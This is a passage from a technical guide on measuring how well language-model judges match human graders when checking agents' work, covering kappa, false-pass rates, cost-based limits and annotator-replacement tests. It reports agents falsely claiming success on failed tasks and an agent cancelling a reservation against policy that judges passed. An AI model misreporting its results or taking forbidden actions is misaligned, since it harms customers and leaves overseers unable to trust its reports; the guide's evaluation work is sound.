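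*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.72 here. The paper describes two judges that looked for violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. Accuracy and macro-F1 were both higher for the judge that missed 36 violations than for the one that missed 20, because the first raised fewer false alarms. Balanced accuracy was higher for the judge that missed 20.

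Another objection is that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. That makes sense if a program can check the answer. For the briefs, the reference labels are human verdicts, so it is still useful to compare the judge's kappa with the kappa between two human graders.

The table below adds a stricter judge, which passes only 116 of the good briefs and 2 of the bad ones.

| Measure | Judge in the example | Stricter judge | Judge that passes everything |
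|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 85% | 77% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0 |
| False-pass rate | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Share of passed briefs that are bad | 12% | 2% | 20% |

The example judge and the stricter judge have the same kappa and almost the same macro-F1, but the example judge passes ten times as many bad briefs. The stricter judge has the lowest percentage agreement, lower even than the judge that passes everything.

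### Why false passes matter most without a reviewer

If a person reads each brief before it goes out, a false pass is a nuisance that the reader can still correct. Without that person, the bad brief reaches whoever asked for it. The probability that this happens is the product of two others:

P(bad and accepted) = P(bad) × P(accepted, given that it is bad)

The last term is the false-pass rate. In the example, the product is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, so if the agent writes 1,000 briefs a week, the judge accepts 100 bad ones at the first check. The stricter judge accepts 10.

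The stricter judge also rejects 220 good briefs a week. This wastes a lot of work, but the agent gets another attempt at each brief, and the team can see the rejections in its records and investigate. A false pass looks the same as a correct pass in those records, and the agent's own account may not reveal it either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined simulated customer-service tasks and found that in some settings agents claimed success in 45–48% of the tasks they had failed. Language-model judges were poor at catching these false claims.

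A low false-pass rate alone does not make a judge usable. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether tool-using agents comply with policies, the judge missed only 4 of 42 violations but flagged 121 of the 165 cases without a violation. Its false-pass rate was about 10%, but its kappa works out to 0.08.

The false-pass rate also differs from the share of passed briefs that are bad, which is 20 of 170, or 12%. The other 88% is the judge's precision. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) uses precision as its main measure for judges of web agents, partly because developers may train a model on the attempts a judge accepts, and any failures among them would contaminate the training data.

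Precision matters to readers because they receive only the briefs that pass. But precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. If the agent got worse and 40% of its briefs were bad, the same judge would still pass half of the bad ones, but the bad share of passed briefs would rise from 12% to 26%. A team that knows only the precision could therefore credit the judge for a high value that is due to the agent writing few bad briefs.

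### Grades on a scale

Some rubrics use grades instead of passes and fails. Microsoft's tool compares the judge's grade with the human grade, both from 1 to 5:

alignment = 100% × (1 − |AI grade − human grade| / 4)

Equal grades score 100%, grades one point apart score 75%, and a 1 against a 5 scores 0%. The tool's guide suggests averaging these scores over all the test cases. The formula sensibly gives small disagreements more credit than large ones, but it doesn't correct for chance, so two graders who chose grades from 1 to 5 at random would average 60%.

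Suppose people give half of the outputs a 4 and the other half a 5, and the judge gives every output a 5. Its average alignment is (75% + 100%) / 2 = 87.5%, within the range that Microsoft calls good. But its kappa is 0, because it doesn't distinguish the 4s from the 5s. The tool's default passing grade is 5, so this judge would pass every output that people fail.

Weighted kappa also gives credit for near misses, but compares the result with chance:

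κ_w = 1 − (average distance observed) / (average distance expected by chance)

With linear weights, the distance is the absolute difference between the two grades. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that difference, so an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one. The judge that always gives a 5 is wrong by half a grade on average. Shuffling its grades among the outputs would change nothing, so the distance expected by chance is also half a grade and κ_w is 0.

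Weighted kappa can still penalize one-step disagreements too lightly when there is a pass mark. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on synthetic chatbot conversations, the judge chose the exact reference grade only 38–58% of the time on the four criteria with ordered grades, but was within one step 85–93% of the time. If the pass mark is 4, a brief that people grade 3 and the judge grades 4 is a false pass. A team with a pass mark should convert both sets of grades to passes and fails and calculate the false-pass rate.

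### Correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the human grade and the judge's grade for the same output, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the grades, so it measures only whether the judge puts the outputs in the same order as people do. For pass-or-fail verdicts the two correlations are identical, and for the 200 briefs they equal 0.49.

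Neither correlation shows whether the judge is too generous. Suppose human graders give a set of briefs grades from 1 to 4, and the judge always gives one grade higher. Both correlations are 1, but if the pass mark is 4, the judge passes every brief that the human graders gave a 3.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used correlation only as a first filter. In the study, 54 models graded answers to questions with known correct answers. Of these models, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human graders' average grades, but only 27 of those 36 also agreed with individual graders at least about as closely as the graders agreed with each other.

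### Matching averages

A team may also compare the judge's average grade with the graders' average. Matching averages are weak evidence of agreement, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the judge passed 20 bad briefs and failed 20 good ones, it would still pass 160 of the 200, as the graders do, but it would be wrong about 40 briefs.

In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe JAMN Bot, a chatbot they built to answer students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and a GPT-5.4 judge graded its answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness, which is whether the university documents given to the chatbot supported them. The people's scores averaged 1.632 and the judge's 1.667, a gap of 0.035. The researchers describe the two as closely aligned because the gap is small.

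The judge gave the same grade as the human raters on only 28 of the 39 answers, and the linear-weighted kappa was 0.40. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.87 on the same measure, so the criterion was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

The result for correctness was worse, with averages 0.202 apart and a kappa of 0.144. When the researchers ran a higher-precision version of the same chatbot model on a different service, kappa for correctness rose to 0.463, even though the judge and its instructions had not changed. Kappa therefore depends on which outputs the judge grades, so the team should measure it on outputs from the agent it will use.

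### Criteria, outputs and rankings

A team can measure agreement on each criterion, on each whole output, or on the ranking of several agents. A judge can agree well with human graders on one of these and poorly on another.

The 200 briefs have six criteria each, which makes 1,200 verdicts. Suppose each of the 40 bad briefs fails exactly one criterion. The judge misses that fault in 20 briefs and identifies it in the other 20. It also wrongly fails one criterion in each of 10 good briefs. That is 30 errors in 1,200 verdicts, so agreement per criterion is 97.5%. But agreement per brief is still 85%, and the judge still passes half of the bad briefs. Agreement per criterion is so high because most verdicts are on criteria that the brief meets, and the judge gets nearly all of those right.

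*OpenComputer* (2026) reports a similar gap on 120 computer tasks. A language-model judge agreed with people on 92.2% of checklist items, but reached the same overall verdict on only 95 tasks, or 79%.

Agreement on rankings is even easier to achieve. Suppose people would pass 80% of one agent's briefs and 60% of another's. If the judge in the example had the same sensitivity and specificity for both, it would pass about 85% and 76%. It would rank the agents correctly while passing half of the bad briefs from each. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, notes that most research on judges measures whether they rank work as people do, which doesn't show what they miss.

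When an agent grades its own work, the overall verdict decides whether a brief goes out, so agreement with human graders needs to be measured on whole outputs. That verdict must also be about the result the reader receives. Rosset and colleagues label web agents separately for how well they worked and whether the user's goal was achieved. An agent blocked by a login page may earn full marks for its work even though the user gets nothing. If the judge and human graders agree only on how well the agent worked, their agreement doesn't justify accepting the result.

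The judge also needs to agree with human graders on each criterion, because the agent uses those verdicts to decide what to revise. The team should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each criterion instead of pooling all 1,200 verdicts. In pooled results, good performance on "sources open" could hide the fact that the judge rarely flags a misleading quotation.

### Consistency and correctness

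Teams often test a judge by running it several times on the same work, but this reveals errors only when the verdicts differ. If two runs disagree on 20% of the briefs, one verdict in each disagreement must be wrong, so the judge's average error rate is at least 10%. The true rate could be higher, because the judge may accept the same misleading quotation in every run.

Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, repeated its own verdicts more consistently than any other judge in their study, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet it often favoured an answer because of its position in the pair. On JudgeBench, a benchmark where one answer is objectively correct, its kappa was only 0.289, the third lowest of 21 judges.

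Likewise, a majority vote over several runs can remove random errors, but not a mistake the judge makes every time. When Rao and Callison-Burch combined repeated verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy rose by at most 1.1 percentage points.

Judge models can agree with one another without agreeing with human graders. Farinas and colleagues had three judge models grade the answers of seven chatbot models. The judges ranked the chatbots very similarly, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 between judges. But people graded the answers of only one chatbot, so the study can't show whether people would have ranked all seven in the same order.

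## Setting the agreement threshold and testing whether it is met

The judge in the running example agrees with the human graders on 85% of the 200 briefs but passes half of the bad ones. To decide whether that is good enough, the team needs a threshold, which it should choose before seeing the results. It can base the threshold on a published scale, on how closely people agree with one another, or on the consequences of mistakes.

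### Published cut-offs

Microsoft sorts average alignment into four bands: poor (below 60%), fair (60–74%), good (75–89%) and excellent (90% or more). It suggests that users who reach the top band can stop refining the rubric and start testing the agent with it. Microsoft offers the bands as general guidelines and says there is no absolute standard. The bands are generous, given how the tool calculates alignment. A judge that always grades one grade too high is rated good, and random grading is rated fair.

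Other teams set a minimum kappa. *PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that plan programming lessons, first tested its judges on 100 cases that two graduate students had also graded. It accepted the judges only if their kappa with the students was at least 0.65, but it doesn't explain why it chose that minimum. The number is just inside the range from 0.61 to 0.80 that Landis and Koch's widely used scale labels "substantial". That label doesn't account for how the verdicts will be used. On the 200 briefs, a judge that passed every good brief and 18 of the 40 bad ones would have a kappa of 0.66, enough to meet the minimum despite a false-pass rate of 45%.

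*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) points out that there is no universal standard for agreement cut-offs, and that the right one may vary between datasets. A fixed cut-off is still a quick way to reject very poor judges, but it can't justify removing the human reviewer.

### Comparing the judge with the spread among people

Han and colleagues took their threshold from human graders. Three experts graded 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with known correct answers, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801. For each judge, the researchers averaged its kappa with the three experts and calculated:

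z = (judge's average kappa − experts' average kappa) / standard deviation of the experts' kappas

A judge counted as human-like if its z was between −1 and 1, meaning its kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average. Of the 54 judges, 23 met both this condition and the earlier correlation filter. Another four had a z above 1, so they agreed with the experts more closely than the experts usually agreed with each other.

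Unlike a fixed kappa, this threshold adapts to the difficulty of the task. But three experts form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. The published scores imply that it was about 0.02. Erratic graders make the test easier to pass. If one expert had been careless and the standard deviation had been 0.10, a judge could have passed with a kappa about 0.10 below the human average. The number of judges that pass also depends heavily on the choice of one standard deviation as the limit. Han and colleagues report that 18 judges qualify with a limit of 0.5 standard deviations and 33 with a limit of 1.96.

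The human average also varies with the judge in the group, the researchers explain. This is why one judge with a kappa of 0.790 received a positive z of 0.31, even though its kappa was below the human average of 0.801.

### A limit derived from costs

For accepting briefs without a reviewer, the most relevant threshold is a maximum false-pass rate, and the team can work it out from its own costs. Let p be the share of briefs that are bad, f the judge's false-pass rate and g its false-fail rate. H is the cost of a human review, L the loss when a bad brief reaches a reader, and R the cost of another attempt after a false fail. Using the judge is cheaper than reviewing every brief if

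p × f × L + (1 − p) × g × R < H

which gives a limit on the false-pass rate:

f < (H − (1 − p) × g × R) / (p × L)

Suppose 20% of briefs are bad, a review costs $20, a bad brief costs the client $500 on average, and another attempt costs $4. For the judge in the example, g is 10/160, or about 0.06, so the limit on f is 19.8%, but its actual false-pass rate is 50%. With 1,000 briefs a week, it would save $20,000 in reviews but cause $50,000 in losses. The stricter judge from the previous section, which passes 5% of bad briefs, would cause $5,000 in losses and $880 in unnecessary extra attempts.

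The loss L has the largest effect on the limit. The limit is about 5% if a bad brief costs $2,000 and about 1% if it costs $10,000. If a bad brief costs less than $100, reviewing the briefs isn't worth the money, and a judge that passes everything would be good enough. L may be hard to estimate, but a team that settles for a kappa of 0.65 also accepts some rate of false passes, without considering what they cost.

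The calculation assumes that a human reviewer catches every bad brief. If reviewers miss 10% of them, the limit rises by ten percentage points, because the judge only has to be better value than a real reviewer. It also assumes that each brief is checked only once. An agent that resubmits a bad brief several times gives the judge several chances to pass it by mistake.

### How human disagreement limits agreement

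A team can set an agreement threshold that even a perfect judge would miss. Suppose each grader matches the settled reference label on 90% of briefs, and the graders' errors are independent. Two graders then agree with each other on 82% of briefs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A perfect judge, which always gave the settled label, would agree with each grader on only 90%. If the team compared the judge with one grader and required 95% agreement, it would reject a perfect judge.

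Better labels raise this ceiling. A majority vote of three such graders would be right 97% of the time, so a perfect judge could reach 97% agreement with it. The gain is smaller if the graders tend to overlook the same faults.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that the ceiling depends on the task, and that a judge's score means little without knowing it. They measured human agreement on 20 datasets with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two graders. Agreement ranged from 0.01, for preferences between synthetic voices, to 0.90.

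Low agreement among human graders is a reason to expect less agreement from the judge, but not to accept more false passes. A misleading brief harms the client just as much when graders find it hard to spot. If the cost calculation allows a false-pass rate of 5%, a single human reviewer who misses 10% of bad briefs isn't good enough either. The team may need two reviewers, or a criterion that people can apply more consistently.

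### When more than one verdict is defensible

Graders can sometimes disagree without either being wrong. A brief on charging stations might end with a cautious sentence about what its sources have in common. One grader could call that a synthesis and another a summary, and both could defend their verdicts. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy. If the graders have to choose one verdict, the team may count the judge as wrong for giving a verdict that a competent person could also defend.

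The team can let graders record that either verdict would be acceptable. Suppose they do so for 20 of the 200 briefs, and 12 of the judge's 30 disagreements are among those 20. On the other 180 briefs, the judge agrees with the graders 162 times, or 90%. The graders must mark the doubtful briefs before they see the judge's verdicts, or they may excuse its errors. The team also needs to decide how to treat doubtful briefs once the judge is in use. Counting them as failures is safer if the possible fault is a misleading citation.

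A majority vote can also hide a fault. If only one of three graders opens the source and finds that a quotation is misleading, the other two outvote her. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to cases where a single grader flags a problem. For the briefs, showing the other graders what she found would be better still.

Sometimes groups of graders disagree with each other. Omar and colleagues tested judges on conversations that people from 13 overlapping demographic groups had graded for safety. Four models were acceptable substitutes for a grader from the whole pool, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, was acceptable in every group. If financial analysts and general readers both use the briefs, the team should check the judge against each group separately.

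### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues designed a statistical test of whether a judge can take the place of a human grader. It needs at least three people who grade the same work independently. With graders A, B and C, it works like this:

1. Set A aside. For each brief, find the share of the remaining graders who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with A.
2. Compare the two shares. Suppose that on 100 briefs the judge's share is higher 8 times, A's is higher 14 times, and they tie 78 times. The judge does at least as well as A on 86% of the briefs, and A does at least as well as the judge on 92%.
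3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from A's figure because the judge is cheaper. The suggested values are 0.2 if the graders are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. With ε = 0.2, the judge's 86% only has to beat 72%.
4. Test whether the difference could be due to chance. Let d be 1 when A's share is higher, −1 when the judge's is higher and 0 for a tie, with mean d̄ and standard deviation s over n briefs. The test statistic is t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n), which is (0.06 − 0.2) / 0.047 = −3.0. The p-value is about 0.002, so the judge wins against A.
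5. Repeat the procedure for B and C, and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the graders, which here means two of the three.

In this example, the judge wins against A even though A agrees with the other graders more often. With ε = 0.1, the same 100 briefs give a p-value of about 0.2, and the judge doesn't win. The test's result therefore still depends on the chosen ε. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed on every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

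Calderon and colleagues accept any value of ε that researchers can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes. However, their rule of thumb sets ε highest, at 0.2, when the graders are experts, because experts are expensive and reliable. Mistakes may be especially serious in work that needs expert graders, so a team that uses 0.2 by default could be too lenient.

They tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed the formal test for replacing a human grader on nine of them. The exception was a set of expert choices between chatbot answers from MT-Bench, the benchmark in Zheng and colleagues' early study of GPT-4 as a judge. Evidence of this kind first made language-model judges respectable, but with plain instructions, none of the six models won against any of the three graders. The dataset was small, with an average of 82 comparisons per grader, and newer judges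 might do better.

When most of the work is good, a judge can pass the test by always giving the top grade. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a dataset of summaries where experts gave 89% of the items the top grade for factual consistency. Such a judge would tie with the human grader often enough to pass. They propose weighting each item by how rare its majority label is, so that the few bad items count as much in total as the many good ones.

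### Graders who read different briefs

The Alternative Annotator Test compares the judge with individual graders, so each person has to grade enough of the same work. That is difficult if a dozen people each have time for only 20 briefs. Omar and colleagues developed the AltRA-Test for this situation. It still needs at least three human verdicts on each brief, but these can come from different people for each brief, and the team doesn't need to know who gave which verdict.

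The test repeatedly draws a random sample of the briefs with replacement. For each brief drawn, it selects three human verdicts and makes a second set in which the judge's verdict replaces one of them. It then calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human sets and for the mixed sets. If the judge is a good substitute, alpha should hardly fall.

The alpha of the mixed sets may fall below the human alpha by at most 0.1 × (1 − human alpha), so the margin is smaller when people agree closely. If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04. The judge passes if the fall stays within this margin in at least about 95% of the random samples.

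Omar and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 using simulations in which they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, judges that were more accurate than the simulated humans passed 98% of the time, and less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate judges passed 88% of the time. These simulations used four grades and six human verdicts per item. Tasks with two grades, or fewer verdicts per item, need more items, so 100 may be too few when three people grade each brief pass or fail.

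On real data, the results depended more on the task than on the model. Judges that reasoned step by step passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. One image dataset came with correct labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

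Passing the test means little if the human graders hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that gave random labels began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The test also cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the human graders, such as accepting a quotation that nobody has checked against its source.

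If three graders each match the reference label 90% of the time and all errors are independent, the two tests should give the results in the table when applied to the briefs for the three judges from the previous section. A's lead is the value of d̄ in the Alternative Annotator Test, and a smaller lead is better for the judge.

| Judge | False-pass rate | A's lead, unweighted | A's lead, weighted for rare labels | Alpha of the mixed sets (all-human: 0.53) |
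|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Judge in the example | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Stricter judge | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Without the weighting, the stricter judge looks worst, and with 200 briefs and ε = 0.2, the judge that passes everything would probably pass the test. The judges are ranked correctly when the weighting is applied, and the one that passes everything fails the test. A team with mostly good briefs should therefore always use the weighted version.

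The AltRA-Test would reject all three, even the stricter judge that the cost calculation would accept, because the mixed sets need an alpha of at least about 0.49. The stricter judge passes a tenth as many bad briefs as the judge in the example, but scores almost the same because the test treats false passes and false fails alike. Both tests help show whether the judge grades like another member of the team, but neither can replace a limit on the false-pass rate.

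### What 200 briefs can show

The team measured its rates on a sample, so the true rates may be higher or lower. For a proportion p measured on n briefs, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For agreement of 85% on 200 briefs, the interval runs from 79% to 89%. Specificity is much less certain because it depends only on the 40 bad briefs. The judge correctly failed 20 of them, so its specificity is 50%, with an interval from 35% to 65%. The stricter judge passed two of the 40, and the interval for its false-pass rate runs from about 1% to 17%. This is enough to show that the rate is below a limit of 20%, but not that it is below 5%.

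The upper end of the interval should be below the limit, because an estimate just below it could easily be luck. The simplest way to plan the test is to calculate how many bad briefs the judge would have to catch without a miss. If its true false-pass rate were equal to the limit, the chance of catching all n bad briefs would be (1 − limit)^n, so n must be large enough to make that chance 5% or less. The table applies this to the costs used earlier, assuming 20% of briefs are bad.

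| Loss from a bad brief | Limit on the false-pass rate | Bad briefs needed, with no false passes | Briefs to grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 20% | 14 | 70 |
| $2,000 | 5% | 59 | 295 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 299 | 1,495 |

These are minimums. A judge with a true false-pass rate of 2.5%, half the 5% limit, would catch all 59 bad briefs less than a quarter of the time. To give a good judge a fair chance of passing, the team needs a larger sample that allows a few false passes.

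Adding bad briefs on purpose can save work, since the false-pass rate doesn't depend on how common they are. The added briefs must contain the kinds of fault that the current agent produces. Briefs from an older, weaker version may have faults that are too easy for the judge to catch.

Testing the judge on individual criteria is harder still. If the 40 bad briefs each fail one of the six criteria, the average criterion has fewer than seven failures. Even if "quotations support" had seven failures and the judge caught them all, its true detection rate could still be as low as 65%. Briefs written for the same assignment may also share a fault, and would then provide less information than the same number of unrelated briefs.

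### Choosing the best of many versions

These intervals assume that the team didn't use the same briefs to choose the rubric. Suppose it tries 20 versions on 50 briefs, and each version truly agrees with people 80% of the time. Each version's measured agreement has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measurements will on average be almost 1.9 standard deviations above the true rate, or about 90%. The team would then report a ten-point improvement even though all the versions are equally good.

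In practice, successive versions share many of their errors, so the inflation is smaller. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the inflation is about five points, which would still lift a rubric from 85% to 90% and into Microsoft's top band. RubricForge's gain on its validation trajectories may be inflated for the same reason, since the researchers used those trajectories to select the rubric.

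Selection can affect formal tests too. When Omar and colleagues let each model use the best of up to five prompting methods, passes rose from 71 to 95 out of 201. Better instructions probably explain some of the rise, but each model also had several chances to pass on the same items.

Microsoft's advice to keep the same test cases between rounds is sensible while the team is still revising, because changing them makes progress hard to measure. But the team shouldn't rely on the final score from those cases, since the revisions bias it. Using fresh briefs for each test removes that bias, but repeated testing still gives an inadequate judge more chances to pass. If it has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. A team that expects to need five attempts could limit the chance of passing an inadequate judge to 1% per test, which keeps the total below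 5%.

### What the held-out test needs

Before grading starts, the team should write down the limit on the false-pass rate, the number of attempts it will allow, and how it will treat briefs with more than one defensible verdict. It should also freeze the rubric, the judge model and the judge's instructions. If the team changes any of these after seeing the results, the test becomes part of the revision process.

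The briefs must be new and come from the current agent, with the same mix of assignments it will get in use. If the team adds bad briefs to the sample, it should keep them separate when calculating overall agreement. At least three people should independently grade a shared part of the sample before discussing it. Each brief needs a verdict overall and on every criterion.

The number of bad briefs matters more than the total. A judge that caught all 40 bad briefs in the example could still have a false-pass rate of up to about 7%, so 40 is too few to test a 5% limit. The test needs at least the 295 briefs in the table. Three graders spending half an hour each on every brief would need about 440 hours in total, which is less than the 500 hours it takes to review one week's output.

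## How well judges match people on agents' work

The held-out test takes hundreds of hours of grading, so a team will want to estimate beforehand how well a judge is likely to match people. Several research groups have compared the two on agents' work. Their results range from a judge that agreed with people on 97% of checklist items to one that approved nearly every forbidden action that people had found. The studies used different tasks and measures, but much of the gap seems to come from what the judge had to check and what evidence it could see.

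### Checklists with one expected outcome

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. The benchmark consists of 120 series of five professional assignments, such as maintaining the design of a computer chip, and each assignment has its own checklist. For every item, the expert who wrote the assignment specifies a single expected outcome and the evidence needed to confirm it. The judge is an agent with tools. It opens the submitted files, looks up records in the simulated office applications, and compares what it finds with reference material that people have verified, so it doesn't have to solve the assignment itself.

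To test the judge, people independently labelled 732 items from 60 submissions and then settled their disagreements. The judge, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched their final labels on 96.86% of the items. Two other agents used as judges had similar match rates, 97.27% for Claude Opus 5 and 95.49% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The DeepSeek judge also graded 556 items three times and gave the same label all three times on 553 of them.

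The study reports only percentage agreement, which can look high even if the judge misses many of the unmet items. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark based on researchers' real working sessions, shows how large this effect can be. Two judge models, DeepSeek and Qwen, agreed on 92.76% of 9,874 checklist items, but their kappa was 0.717. Qwen passed 648 of the 1,764 items that DeepSeek failed. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was right, but if DeepSeek's verdicts were the reference labels, Qwen's false-pass rate would be 37%.

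The 96.86% figure also applies to single items, whereas a submission passes only if it meets every item on its checklist. The judge made 23 errors on the 60 submissions. If each error changed the verdict on a different submission, agreement on whole submissions would be only 62%. If all the errors fell in submissions that failed for other reasons, it would be 100%.

Longer checklists make the judge more likely to reject a flawless submission. The 60 submissions had an average of 12 labelled items each, but the benchmark's checklists average 27. If the judge wrongly failed 3.14% of met items, and its errors were independent, it would reject 32% of flawless submissions with 12 items and 58% of those with 27. The effect is smaller for the briefs because their rubric has only six criteria.

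### Scores for each step

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to score both how well an agent works and what it delivers. The benchmark has 320 tasks in fields such as finance, law and travel. At each turn, the judge scores whether the agent's step serves the goal, how efficient it is, how well it uses information the agent already has, and whether the agent checks its results.

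The rubrics describe what earns each score. In one task, the agent has to reconcile sales records in three files. An agent that opens all three in one call can earn the highest score for efficiency, while one that opens them over three turns gets a middling score.

Three people with professional experience in software engineering, data analysis and compliance auditing scored 50 turns with the same rubrics, after practising on five others. With four scores per turn, there were 200 scores to compare with those of the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Kappa was 0.851 between the judge and the people's average, and 0.874 among the three people. When the judge and the people disagreed, their scores were within one level of each other 87% of the time.

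On these numbers, the judge agrees with people almost as well as another person does. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because an average of three people's scores contains less random error than one person's scores and is therefore easier to agree with. The Alternative Annotator Test avoids this problem by comparing the judge and the person with the same graders. The 200 scores also come from only 25 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 200 independent scores would.

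Claude Opus 4.8 may have had another advantage as the judge, because it also wrote some of the rubrics. Experts wrote rubrics for 40 of the tasks, and Claude generated the others from those examples, with people reviewing the results. Wu and colleagues compared only Claude's scores with people's. Three other models graded the same trajectories, and the four judges' scores correlated at 0.81 on average, but another judge might still match people less well on rubrics that Claude wrote.

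A larger problem with using these scores to accept work is that most of them rate the agent's process. One agent had to find a university paper and calculate the volume of a fish bag described in it. On the third turn it opened an irrelevant page and scored 0.07 out of 1, but its final answer was correct. Another agent stayed on track and used its information well in the early turns, but it never checked its work properly and failed the task. Across the benchmark, the correlation between process scores and task success was only 0.466. Even a judge that scored every step exactly as people do could therefore give little assurance that the result is fit to deliver.

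### Research reports

The study by Sharma and colleagues is closest to the running example. Nine expert annotators graded 303 reports that three commercial research agents wrote in answer to the 101 questions in *ResearchRubrics*. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the same reports. With each criterion graded as either met or unmet, the judges' macro-F1 against the experts was between 0.72 and 0.76.

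Sharma and colleagues note that this is higher than the 0.709 reported for HealthBench, a benchmark for health advice whose developers compared their grader with physicians. The two benchmarks have different tasks and criteria, so the small difference is weak evidence about which judge is better. Sharma and colleagues also estimate that their best judge is at least 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people.

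A macro-F1 in this range isn't enough to tell whether a judge can be trusted to accept work, because the judge in the running example and the stricter, much safer judge both score within it.

The researchers also tried a third grade, "partially satisfied". Macro-F1 fell by 16 to 22 points, to between 0.53 and 0.57, and they concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity. Some of that fall comes from the measure, because random guessing scores 0.50 with two equally common grades but only 0.33 with three. Even allowing for this, the judges' scores fell from about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement to about a third of the way, so the third grade did make the task harder. A team that accepts or rejects briefs has little need for a third grade, since a quotation that only partly supports its claim should fail anyway.

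The wording of the criteria made a large difference too. With two grades, adding a few short examples to each criterion raised macro-F1 by one to three points. When the researchers instead had a language model expand and rephrase the criteria, macro-F1 fell by 19 to 22 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. They suggest the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

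This is a warning for anyone who uses a model to refine a rubric, although Sharma and colleagues had the model elaborate criteria that experts had already refined. Microsoft's tool also differs in showing the model where people and the judge disagreed. A team should still compare every automatic rewrite with the previous version, and keep the shorter one if its scores match people's just as well.

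### Forbidden actions in customer service

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found much poorer results on tau2-bench, the successor to the customer-service simulation on which Quinn and colleagues tested RubricForge. Agents handled 2,160 conversations with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. After each conversation, the benchmark checked whether the database was in the correct state. A judge that read the conversations agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of them. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time.

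In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel a flight reservation, and the agent did so even though the airline's policy did not allow it. The conversation ended smoothly and politely, and the judge passed it, but the benchmark failed it because the reservation should still have existed.

The 56.2% measures agreement with a database check, which is itself imperfect. Im cites an earlier study of the airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of the agents' database changes broke the policy even though the final state was correct. To get a better standard, two annotators independently labelled 120 conversations. They judged separately whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

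The annotators confirmed that the agent made a forbidden change in 11 conversations. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the version. Giving it the policy document or the complete transcript did not help. A judge using the strongest model in the study passed 6 of the 11. With the policy document, that judge caught all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

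These rates are uncertain because they come from only 11 cases. If a judge passes 10 of the 11, the 95% interval for its false-pass rate is 62% to 98%, and if it passes 6, the interval is 28% to 79%. Even 28% is above the 20% limit calculated for briefs whose errors cost $500 each, and an improper cancellation or refund may cost more.

A simple rule with no language model caught all 11. For each conversation, it compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one:

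| | The agent changed the database | The agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The task called for a change | pass | fail |
| The task called for no change | fail | pass |

None of the judges agreed with the human labels significantly better than this rule did. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks, because the rule takes the first fact from the benchmark's answer key. When a change is forbidden, the rule therefore catches it by definition. A company whose agent talks to real customers has no answer key. The rule would also pass an agent that changed the wrong reservation, as long as the task called for some change.

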